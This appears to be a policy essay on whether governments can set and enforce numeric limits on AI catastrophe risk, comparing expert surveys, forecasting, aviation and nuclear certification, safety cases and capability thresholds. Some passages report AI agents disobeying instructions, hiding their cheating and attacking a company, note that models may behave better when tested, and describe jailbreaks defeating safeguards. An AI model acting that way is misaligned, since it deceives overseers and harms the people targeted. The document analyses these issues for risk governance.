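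A 2025 framework by Wisakanto and co-authors adapts probabilistic risk assessment from nuclear engineering to AI. The original method assumes that engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which is hard for an AI that people can use for almost anything. The framework therefore starts from the AI system's characteristics instead of a few well-known attacks. According to the workshop report, assessors work through the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They consider what could go wrong through the system's competence as well as its incompetence. They then trace paths from the system to possible harms, and from harms back to the system. Finally, they place the risk in a band instead of giving an exact probability.

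This approach is less likely to miss a danger that nobody has thought to model, and bands avoid implying more precision than poor evidence supports. But bands still need boundaries, and if a threshold of 1 in 100,000 falls in the middle of a band, the assessment cannot show whether a system in that band meets it.

### Checking an estimate

Insurers can check flood risk estimates against records of floods. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe, and even many years without one would be weak evidence of safety. Being 95% confident that a model's yearly risk is below a small probability p requires observing about 3/p model-years without a catastrophe. For a threshold of 1 in 100,000, that is 300,000 model-years. With 80 frontier models in use, this would take 3,750 years, and all the models would have to be equally safe throughout.

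Analysts can still test an estimate indirectly. They can vary each input to see which ones change the answer, and focus their research on those. They can also build several models with different assumptions and compare the results, as weather forecasters do. According to the workshop report, agreement on how safeguards rank may matter more for decisions than exact figures. Two models might disagree by a factor of 50 about yearly damage but agree that better monitoring would reduce it more than stricter access rules, which would be enough to decide which safeguard to adopt first.

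A risk threshold is more demanding because applying it requires a numeric estimate of the risk. Jackson and colleagues also point out that any set of scenarios covers only some of the ways things could go wrong, so many current methods in effect produce a lower bound on the risk. A regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough needs an upper bound. If nine modelled scenarios add up to half the permitted risk, the system may still exceed the limit because of a tenth scenario that nobody modelled.

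Estimates also go out of date quickly. According to the January 2026 paper, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had reported a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A model based on 2024 attack data would have missed both.

### A Delphi study of 272 experts

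A quicker approach is to ask experts directly for the probability of a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries this way between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. About 79% of them completed all three rounds.

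The study divided AI risks into 24 categories. For each category, the experts who felt qualified to judge it spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by late 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies continue as they are, and then assuming that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

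If practices continue unchanged, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within the five years. The most severe were:

| Category | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
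| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

With practical safeguards, five categories still stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

"Catastrophe" here includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to society that is hard to quantify, such as global democratic collapse. At $10 million per life, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, so the financial threshold is about 100 times lower than the one for deaths. The team originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. An expert who added up the losses over five years could reasonably give a high probability of "catastrophe" to a costly but familiar problem like online fraud.

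A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year if the risk is constant. That is about 200 times the loosest limit that the IAPS researchers suggested for events that kill 1,000 people, and two million times the loosest of Russell's limits for extinction. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat 10% over five years as intolerable. This is clearly true for a million deaths, but a 2% yearly chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $2 billion a year, which a government might accept from a large and useful industry. The limits from other industries also mostly apply to a single site or activity, whereas each of the study's categories covers AI worldwide.

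The probabilities for the categories cannot be added up either, because the categories overlap heavily. An AI that helped somebody make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 categories each had an independent 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely, but that calculation does not apply to overlapping categories. The study did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was, and the team warns against inferring it.

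The panel was probably biased towards high estimates. Some participants nominated themselves, and each expert rated only the risks they knew best, which may also be the ones they worry about most. The co-authors, many of whom served on the panel, include Caputo, Murray, Raman and Ziosi, who have all worked on ways of estimating or limiting AI risk. The confidence intervals in the table don't capture this bias, because they measure only how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar people.

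The study is better evidence for its rankings than for its probabilities. The team wanted to find which risks deserve the most attention, and a bias that raises every number affects the order less. The order still depends somewhat on the measure used. When the experts picked their top three concerns from all 24 categories, overreliance on AI came eighth, but it came 20th for severity.

### Forecasters disagree by large factors

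People with a record of accurate predictions usually give lower probabilities of disaster than specialists in the risk in question. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an unusually good record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. The groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates still differed by a factor of about eight.

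For catastrophes by 2030, Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35%, far below their own panel's 10%. The figures may not conflict, because the tournaments counted only disasters that killed about 800 million people. If a disaster's probability were inversely proportional to its death toll, a 10% chance of a million deaths would mean a 0.0125% chance of 800 million, which is within the tournament range. But this comparison ignores the panel's financial criterion, and nobody knows whether AI disasters follow such a rule.

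The study also describes its results as within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms. For a 10% estimate, this allows anything from 1% to 100%. A government choosing between a strict and a loose limit would want a narrower range.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound method for estimating the risk of extinction from AI. Car insurers estimate risk by counting similar past events, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. Astronomers calculate the risk from asteroids using a well-tested theory, but there is no such theory of AI. The only remaining method is subjective judgement, which isn't a measurement even when people express it as a percentage.

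Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting very unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 rare events a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of the events happens. That outcome has a 37% chance if the first forecaster is right and a 90% chance if the second is, so it does little to show which one is right, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

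In a 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers accept that AI creates real risks, especially when people misuse it, but think the debate spends too much time on extinction. They want to examine the actual pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind any calculation of the risk. Both have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of doom, and they say they have no special expertise in AI.

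One of the essay's examples is a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND of ways AI could cause human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there aren't enough warheads, but it found it plausible that an AI could secretly produce powerful greenhouse gases on a huge scale. The essay argues that an AI that could take over that much industry could presumably make more warheads too. The example shows that a scenario that looks rigorous can depend on one arbitrary assumption, which a probability would have hidden.

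The strongest reply is that every decision to allow or block a model implies a judgement about its risk, so governments cannot avoid making one by leaving it unwritten. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts find where they disagree and correct each other, which is much harder when one side calls a risk "low" and the other "serious". They also point out that the nuclear power and aviation industries took decades to develop reliable methods for estimating risk.

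Those industries also use expert judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study by the SaferAI team, notes that the US nuclear regulator uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. But nuclear experts mostly fill gaps in what is already known about pumps, valves and human error, while AI experts often have to supply nearly the whole estimate.

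These replies justify making and publishing estimates, but they do not show that the estimates are accurate enough to decide whether a company may release a product. A government could reasonably use a rough estimate to allocate research funding and still refuse to base a ban on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism concerns estimates of extinction risk, so it applies much less to estimates of yearly losses from ransomware attacks.

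### Misuse and loss of control

The difference between these two dangers probably matters more than the choice of method. People already commit fraud, break into computers and sometimes try to make biological weapons, so an estimate of misuse risk can begin with how often they try without AI and how often they succeed.

This baseline is far from complete, even for cyberattacks. Criminals rarely publicise their failures, and victims may hide attacks to protect their reputation. Biological attacks are much rarer, so their baseline is weaker still, though researchers can at least run controlled studies of uplift. According to the workshop report, no field outside cybersecurity has an equivalent of the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, so each team that models a biological attack has to define the attack's steps itself.

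Escapes of AI systems from human control have no such history. There are no attackers to count, and nobody knows which steps an escape would require. Experiments such as the oversight games behind the Compton constant cover only parts of the problem. A system that can tell when it is being tested might also behave better during the test than afterwards. Using AI to simulate the experts, as SaferAI did for cyberattacks, would be especially awkward, because the system would be helping to estimate the danger of systems like itself.

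The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some of the best evidence so far. OpenAI's agents disobeyed their instructions and covered up their cheating. The Breakthrough Journal essay stresses the unusual conditions. The agents had impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets and a poorly secured test environment, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off its standard safeguards. The essay argues that such incidents provide little evidence about commercial products with reasonable protections. That is a fair objection to treating the attack as a preview of extinction, although the agents did attack a real company.

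Neither side can turn the incident into a yearly probability without knowing how many similar tests ended without an attack, how often ordinary users create similar conditions, and how likely such an attack is to grow into a catastrophe. Developers could supply the first two figures, at least roughly, if they recorded and shared near misses, but the third would still depend on judgement.

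## Can a regulator enforce a probability that cannot be measured?

For decades, aviation and nuclear regulators have enforced rules built around very small probabilities, mostly by checking things other than the probability itself. They do this because testing alone can't show that a disaster is rare enough. These checks depend heavily on long experience with similar machines, and there is very little such experience with frontier AI.

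### How much testing a small probability takes

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate r per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is about e^(−rn), which drops to 5% when rn is about 3. A tester who has seen no failures in 3/r hours can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below r. For a rate of 1 in 1,000 per hour, the test takes 3,000 hours, or about four months. For one in a billion per hour, it takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. If the system fails once during that longer test, the tester needs about 4.7 billion hours in total.

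Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough to make the test practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a computer allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. If the computer only just met that standard, testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and testers with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies because such systems are expensive.

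One shortcut engineers have tried is to fix each fault as it appears, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extend the line to the required rate. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six experimental programs. To reach the target, testers would have to find and remove between 9 and 58 faults per program, and finding the last one would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, because the faults that remain late in testing rarely cause errors. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

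Another shortcut is to build the system from parts whose failure rates testers can measure. If three separately written programs each fail once in 1,000 hours, and they fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can demonstrate independence at that level without the enormous tests the method is supposed to replace. If a shared mistake made all three programs fail together once in 100,000 hours, the true rate would be 10,000 times the calculated one. An AI developer has the same problem if it multiplies the failure rates of a model's safety training, its filters and its monitoring, because one cleverly worded request might get past all three.

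Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that rarely have to act but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected time to test for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure is about 16 months. This is relevant to AI because a computer can put millions of questions to a model quickly. But somebody also has to judge whether each answer was acceptable, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than producing it.

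A yearly risk of catastrophe doesn't fit the exception, because the event depends on what attackers, customers and other systems do over months. Developers also replace their models long before they could accumulate the 300,000 model-years without a catastrophe needed to show that a limit of 1 in 100,000 is met. Retraining changes a model far more than a repair changes a program. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, so the only apparent way to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time again.

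### What aviation and nuclear regulators check

For hardware, much of the evidence comes from measurement. In the earlier example, each of the two pumps failed once in a million hours, a rate the manufacturer can verify by running 1,000 pumps for about four months. The one-in-a-billion figure for losing both pumps combines the measured rates with an argument that the pumps fail independently, and the regulator reviews that argument.

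This method covers parts that wear out or break, but not mistakes in the design. Littlewood and Strigini note that aviation's limit of one in a billion excludes software faults. Regulators rely instead on the process by which the software was written. Engineers classify each function by how bad its failure would be, and worse failures require a more demanding process. The main aviation standard, DO-178, requires developers to trace each requirement through the design, the code and the tests. Methods for predicting software reliability were considered when the standard was written, but it gives no guidance on them. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the reason, which is that available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

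The general industrial standard IEC 61508 works similarly. A company assigns each safety function one of four integrity levels before designing it, and higher levels require more evidence. The standard recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at the top level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

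The probability therefore helps to decide how much work the developer must do, and inspectors check that work. But the evidence that the work achieves the probability is weaker than the paperwork suggests. For example, DO-178 requires a very costly form of test coverage for the most critical software, and years after its introduction studies had still not established how much it helped.

Design rules partly make up for a probability that regulators can't measure. Aviation rules, for example, don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so an error in a calculated probability does less harm. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* goes further and argues that engineers should choose designs that others can analyse, with few interacting components and simple ways of failing. Nuclear regulators combine design rules and licence conditions with the operator's probabilistic risk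 assessment. Reviewers can check the assessment's data on valves and pumps and ask which accidents it leaves out, but they can't check its final figure directly.

### Downer's argument

John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, argues in his book *Rational Accidents* that regulators do not really verify the extreme reliability they certify. Tests and calculations always depend on judgements about how well they represent the real world. For example, engineers fire dead birds into running jet engines, but they have to decide how many birds, of what size and at what speed, fairly represent a flock. An aircraft involves a great many such judgements, and a failure rate of one in a billion leaves no room for small errors in them.

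Downer accepts that modern airliners are extraordinarily reliable. In his account, manufacturers achieved this by changing designs slowly, flying them for enormous numbers of hours and learning from every accident. But the public sees a calculation that seems to prove safety in advance, and then trusts similar calculations for technologies without such a history. Reactors are his main concern, because there are few of them, their designs vary and their accidents are too harmful for society to learn from many.

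Regulators can reasonably reply that the FAA doesn't treat a calculation as sufficient proof, and that it justifies its numbers by the safety record of aircraft designed to meet them. If 10,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, they fly 30 million hours in total. One year without an accident from system faults would be enough to support aviation's overall target of less than one such accident in 10 million hours, although confirming the limit for a single type of failure would take a century.

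Levy and Perl also cite the claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. Their source dates from 2011, before the two 737 MAX crashes. Even those crashes fit the claim in a narrow sense, because the flight control software largely did what its designers had specified, and the specification was dangerous. Checking software against its specification offers little protection when the specification itself is dangerous.

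These replies support aviation's practice more than the method in general, because they show that a regulator can use an unverified number successfully when the design is stable and the fleet is large. That is close to Downer's own explanation. The nuclear record is less reassuring. At least five power reactors have suffered severe core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years, while the US guideline is one per 10,000. Many of the world's reactors never had to meet the US guideline, and five is a small number, but the comparison gives little reason to trust calculated risks without a large record.

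Past use is a weaker guide to future risk for frontier AI than for nuclear power. People use the leading models so heavily that a developer could learn a lot about common harms within weeks. But each generation has abilities that the previous one lacked, so years of harmless use of an old model are weak evidence that a new one won't help somebody make a biological weapon. A regulator could copy aviation's paperwork within a few years, but that paperwork is backed by decades of gradual change in aircraft, and frontier AI has no comparable history.

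### Mean, median or upper bound

If regulators can't measure the risk, a numeric limit applies to an estimate, and the estimate is usually a range. The rule then has to specify which statistic must stay below the limit.

Suppose experts think a model's yearly risk of causing a particular disaster lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. They put a 5% chance on the risk being lower than that range and a 5% chance on its being higher. Suppose also that their uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. The middle of the range is then 1 in 10,000, because it is 100 times above the bottom and 100 times below the top. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the three obvious statistics give these results:

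| Statistic | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | Passes, ten times below the limit |
| Mean | About 1 in 200 | Fails, five times above the limit |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 100 | Fails, ten times above the limit |

The mean is 50 times the median because a small chance of very high risk raises the mean much more than the median. For a lognormal distribution, the mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. Here σ is about 2.8, which gives the factor of 50. About seven-eighths of the mean comes from the 5% chance that the risk is above 1 in 100. The distribution also includes some probabilities above 1, which are impossible. Capping them at 1 lowers the mean to about 1 in 250, which still fails.

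The mean is the best choice in theory. If the experts' uncertainty is taken at face value, the overall probability of the disaster equals the mean, so the mean is the right figure for comparing expected deaths or costs. The NRC's 1986 safety goal policy uses mean estimates for this comparison. But the mean depends mostly on the high end of the range, which experts know least about. Two careful panels that agree on the median could differ tenfold on the mean.

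The median is much steadier, but using it gives developers little reason to study their models' risks. A developer that knows almost nothing about its model's risk could report the same median as one that has studied it for a year, and pass just as easily. Using the mean or the 95th percentile would give developers more reason to do research. If further tests narrowed the range in the example to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the median would stay the same, but the mean would fall to about 1 in 3,800 and pass. The 95th percentile would be exactly at the limit.

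An upper bound such as the 95th percentile gives the strongest incentive to reduce uncertainty and resembles the 95% confidence level used in statistical tests, but it also blocks more safe models. For severe and irreversible harms, a rule based on the mean seems the least a government should accept, and the government could use an upper bound where it wants extra caution. Requiring any of the three statistics would be better than leaving the choice open, because a developer could otherwise pick the statistic after seeing the estimate.

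Companies often set thresholds without accounting for uncertainty. Ziosi and colleagues find that company thresholds frequently lack the safety margin that the EU's Code of Practice requires.

### Whose estimate counts, and who has to prove it

A regulator that distrusts a company's estimate can make its own. Koessler and colleagues think this may be necessary because the company has a reason to report a low figure, but they warn that checking estimates case by case takes a lot of effort and expertise. The two estimates may also fall on opposite sides of the limit. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the company could defensibly put the risk at 1 in 2,000 and the regulator at 1 in 500. A court could hardly rule on which was correct, but it could decide whether the regulator had followed a published method and considered the company's evidence. A workable law would therefore probably make the regulator's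 estimate final unless the company could show a serious error in that process.

The burden of proof may matter as much as the limit. In the lognormal example, there is about a 21% chance that the true risk is above 1 in 1,000. If the regulator had to show that the risk was more likely than not above the limit, it would lose, and the developer could release the model. If the developer had to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below the limit, the developer would lose on the same evidence. When the risk is this uncertain, a strict limit with the burden on the regulator could be weaker in practice than a looser limit with the burden on the developer.

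Safety cases are the usual proposal for putting the burden of proof on the developer. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model adds less than 5 in a million to the yearly probability of a large biological attack", and divides it into smaller claims, which might be that the model gives novices little help with growing a pathogen and that its filters stop most people who ask. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a trial with volunteers or a record of attempts to defeat the filters. A reviewer can then reject a specific step, which is easier than arguing about the final figure. Britain's Ministry of Defence took this approach when it simplified its software standards and asked contractors to justify the reliability of each system they delivered.

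Frontier developers have begun to use safety cases for particular risks. Some researchers propose more ambitious ones that would show that the probability of a catastrophe stays below an acceptable level for as long as the model is in use. Ziosi and colleagues question whether the method suits such a fast-changing technology. Safety cases came from mature engineering fields, where people know most of the ways a system can fail. They lose value when the risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, and they can't rule out a danger that nobody thought of. A long, well-organised document might also create a false sense of safety.

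That is a good reason to doubt a safety case that concludes with a tiny probability, but a much weaker reason to reject the format. If a developer can't support one of its smaller claims, a regulator can refuse permission without calculating anything. The method works best for finding reasons to refuse. A regulator should be slower to treat the lack of a visible flaw as proof that the risk is below the limit, and it would need staff whose job is to look for what the developer left out.

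### Outside assessors

Of the 98 statements in the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts agreed most strongly that thresholds should be verifiable by external actors (1.56 out of 2). They preferred accredited third parties as the verifiers (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). But they also agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23), and without such methods no assessor, accredited or not, can measure the probability of a catastrophe.

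An assessor can still find errors and omissions if it is truly independent of the developer. Ziosi and colleagues describe studies of early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, decided what it would examine, and could sometimes block the publication of bad results. Such arrangements also tend to favour quick quantitative tests over slower research into how people use a system. Financial auditing has long had similar conflicts of interest.

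The proposed remedies mostly remove the developer's control over who assesses its models, how they are paid and what they publish. Governments could pay for audits from a common fund, rotate assessors from an approved list, and give them a legal right to publish critical findings. Researchers who test models in good faith could get protection from lawsuits and account suspensions. These measures seem sensible, but they don't solve the shortage of qualified assessors. Only a few well-funded organisations have the expertise and computing power to examine a frontier model thoroughly, so there might be very few assessors to rotate.

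Assessors also need access to more than a model's outputs, because tests find more dangers when assessors can also examine the model's inner workings, its training data or information on how customers use it. Developers worry that such access could lead to theft or leaks. Researchers have suggested secure facilities where assessors could examine a model without taking anything away. There is no agreement yet on how much access an assessment requires.

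### Penalties for bad procedure

A regulator that can't prove the risk was too high may be able to prove the company estimated it badly. It could penalise a developer that hid a test result, left out a known route to disaster, ignored the required statistic, or changed an assumption without recording why. Whether a developer did any of these things is an ordinary factual question, similar to those courts deal with in accounting cases. New York's law already works a little like this, since the state can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks.

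Procedural rules can also cover how a company produces its estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest requiring more assessors, with more varied backgrounds and some from outside the company. But a company can follow every step and still reach a figure that is far too low, especially if it influenced the steps. Inspectors may then spend their time checking whether documents exist. A regulator can reduce this problem by requiring companies to estimate things it can check later.

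Suppose a developer's risk estimate assumes that its filters stop 99% of dangerous biological requests, but monitoring after release shows that they stop only 95%. Five times as many requests get through as the developer assumed, and the regulator can prove this without knowing the probability of an attack. The regulator could order a new estimate and penalise a company whose assumptions repeatedly turned out too favourable. Standard risk management already includes comparing predictions with outcomes, but Ziosi and colleagues find that the data needed to do this for AI remain scattered and are mostly provided voluntarily. Governments would therefore have to make developers collect and share usage and incident records.

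### Certifying a failure rate by sampling

The closest thing to direct measurement is the statistical certificate that Levy and Perl propose. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. A developer or an independent tester then samples the system's behaviour under those conditions and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. If the bound is below the authority's limit, the system gets the certificate. Anyone with access to the system can repeat the test, because it doesn't require examining the system's internals.

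For an image-recognition system, the tool takes a picture that the system classifies correctly and alters it many times with random disturbances, such as noise or glare. Each time, it records how confident the system was in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be mathematically transformed to follow one, the tool uses the curve to estimate how often a disturbance would cause a mistake. A companion tool repeats this for many pictures and combines the results. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the estimates differed from exact counts by less than 1% and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours.

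This method is useful for fairly common failures, but the evidence doesn't show that it works for rates as low as one in a billion. In a text example, it estimated that 94.44% of outputs were robust when the true share was 94.61%. That gap of 0.17 percentage points is small for most purposes, but it is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion. To guarantee such a small rate, Levy and Perl rely on a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. Applied directly, with 99% confidence and a margin of one in a billion, it would need about 2 billion billion samples, which would take roughly 70,000 years at a million samples a second. Part of the difficulty comes from the formula, since a plain test that saw no failures would need only about 4.6 billion samples. Their main example, an automatic braking system with a limit of one in a billion per hour, demonstrates the procedure but includes no measured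 failure rate.

Language models are harder to certify this way. When the disturbances are typing errors, their scores often don't follow the bell curve, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks and situations outside the tested range, and they list general-purpose models as an open problem.

The exclusion of attacks is the most serious for AI catastrophes. Suppose a test shows that a model's safeguards fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 randomly worded requests about dangerous pathogens. This test is practical, since about 30,000 requests without a failure would be enough. But if the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, an attacker who tries 10,000 random wordings has about a 63% chance of finding one that works, and attackers can improve on that by learning from each attempt. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants found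 more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

A government could still certify narrower properties, such as how often a filter misses known types of dangerous request or how often an agent exceeds its permissions in ordinary use. Those rates could be inputs to a risk model, and a regulator could enforce limits on them, but certifying them wouldn't establish how likely a catastrophe is. According to research that Levy and Perl cite, small changes in formatting alone can make leading models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time, so some failures are far more frequent than one in a billion and can be measured.

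### Estimates that come out low

A limit gives companies a reason to produce estimates just below it. Koessler and colleagues point out that estimating AI risk involves so much judgement that a company can get the answer it wants and make it look plausible. A company can do this without lying. If a risk estimate multiplies five uncertain quantities and a company lowers each by 30%, the result falls by 83%, yet reviewers might consider each of the five choices reasonable.

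A company could have separate assessors estimate the probability of each step in a biological attack: planning it, then acquiring, growing, preparing, and releasing the pathogen. No assessor would know the total, so it would be harder to adjust an answer to get below the limit. But somebody still has to choose the steps and the assessors. The steps also depend on one another, because a group that has managed to grow a pathogen is probably better than average at the later steps too. Assessors who don't know what the earlier steps assume may therefore give answers that are too low, even without any bias.

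A regulator could also require a company to commit to its risk model and its assumptions about attackers before testing a new AI model, so that it can't adjust them after seeing the results. For things that don't depend on the AI model, such as the number of groups that might attempt an attack, the regulator could require every developer to use the same figures. Companies would then have fewer assumptions to choose for themselves, which would make it easier to find the cause of an unusually low estimate. The common figures could all be wrong in the same direction, though, so the regulator would need to publish and revise them.

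A company has much more reason to understate its risk estimate if exceeding the limit means a ban than if it means further tests and a report to the regulator. Koessler and colleagues note that this incentive also weakens when governments use the risk threshold only to set capability thresholds, because an estimate then affects a particular release less directly. The incentive doesn't disappear, since companies can still see where a capability threshold would affect their products. A softer limit tends to produce more honest estimates but gives the regulator less power to act on them.

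### What an unverifiable limit achieves

A regulator can use a numeric limit to stop the most dangerous models even if nobody can measure their risk precisely. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 and every credible estimate for a model lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the model exceeds the limit whichever estimate is right. The limit gives little guidance when estimates fall close to it, because a modest change in assumptions can change the result. The regulator then has to rely on other evidence.

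Littlewood and Strigini similarly defended aviation's number. A rate of one in a billion per hour means about a one in ten chance that a given type of failure happens at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They considered this a reasonable requirement even though nobody could validate it, and warned against concluding that such numbers are meaningless. They also thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numeric requirements when everything around it has them. For AI, a stated limit would give developers a design target and could determine how much evidence they have to supply, as integrity levels do in industry.

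A limit also puts the company's estimate and the reasons for it on file before anything goes wrong. After an accident, investigators could see which assumption failed and whether the company had grounds for it. Without a limit, a company that had never written down an acceptable risk could say afterwards that it had judged the risk to be low.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that numeric risk scores can hide uncertainty and give a false impression of precision. If a company advertised that its model met a government limit of one in a million, customers would reasonably assume that somebody had measured the risk. To avoid misleading them, a rule would have to require the company to publish the range and main assumptions with the result, and forbid it to present the estimate as a measurement.

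Levy and Perl compare choosing an acceptable failure rate with choosing a speed limit, since a speed limit also implies that society tolerates some deaths. The comparison is fair for choosing the limit but not for enforcing it. Governments limit speed, which a police officer can measure, and do not require each driver to keep the probability of killing somebody below a fixed number.

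## What could governments set instead of a probability?

A government that doubts it can enforce a probability threshold could instead limit what models can do, ban some capabilities or uses outright, require every reasonable safeguard, or cap how much a model adds to an existing danger. It could compare these rules by whether an outsider can check compliance, whether the rule limits harm or only a proxy for it, how fast the rule goes out of date, and who decides how much danger is acceptable.

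### One model to compare the rules

In an invented example, ten groups a year attempt a biological attack that would kill 1,000 people. Without frontier AI, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so the yearly risk is about 1 in 10,000. A developer wants to release a model that would triple the chance of success for any group that got its full help. The developer's safeguards would keep eight of the ten groups from getting that help. The other two would each gain an extra 2 in 100,000 chance of success, so the model would add 4 in 100,000 to the yearly risk.

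Under a risk threshold of 1 in 100,000, the developer would have to improve its safeguards until they stopped 95% of groups. But if honest estimates of the added risk ranged from 0.4 to 40 in 100,000, the developer could pick one that was already below the threshold.

### Capability thresholds set by the state

A state could base a capability threshold for biology on a trial with volunteers who have no laboratory training. The threshold might apply to any model whose users complete at least 15 percentage points more of a set of practical tasks than people with only the internet. Developers of such models would need safeguards that stop 90% of mock attackers in an outside test. If volunteers complete 45% of the tasks with the hypothetical model and 20% without it, the model is over the threshold. If its safeguards stop only 80% of mock attackers, the developer has to raise that to 90% before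 release. The model would then add 2 in 100,000 to the yearly risk, if the safeguards work as well against real groups.

Governments could set a capability threshold instead. Another laboratory could repeat the test for it, so this rule is much easier to enforce than a limit on probability. Companies also know how to work with these thresholds. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), every company policy that METR studied in 2024 used them.

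Officials could also approve thresholds that companies propose. These would probably fit each company's models better, but two companies could end up with different limits for the same capability, and an agency with too few experts might approve whatever it received.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes another option, outcome-based thresholds, which specify a scenario in which a malicious user causes an unacceptable outcome with the model's help. These thresholds are closer to the harm, but nobody can test the last step of a biological attack.

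A capability threshold can go out of date within months. A trial designed for a chatbot that answers questions would miss the risk from an agent that orders materials and plans experiments. The threshold also doesn't cover anything outside the model, so if the number of groups trying to misuse the model doubled, the risk would double and it would still comply.

### Red lines

Governments could set a red line, which rules something out whatever the safeguards, to try to avoid deciding how much risk to accept. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to arms control and humanitarian law. States ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, instead of managing their risks, because they treat some risks as intolerable in any amount.

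For AI, some of the earliest proposals came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, called for domestic regulation and international cooperation to enforce red lines, including one on systems that can copy or improve themselves without human oversight. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, on the website of the research group FAR.AI, lists the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories of this statement and the next one, from Venice.

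IDAIS's Venice statement, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, dealt with enforcement. Developers would have to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does. An international body could later set verification standards, and countries could refuse market access to anyone who ignored them. A further meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 focused on the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend.

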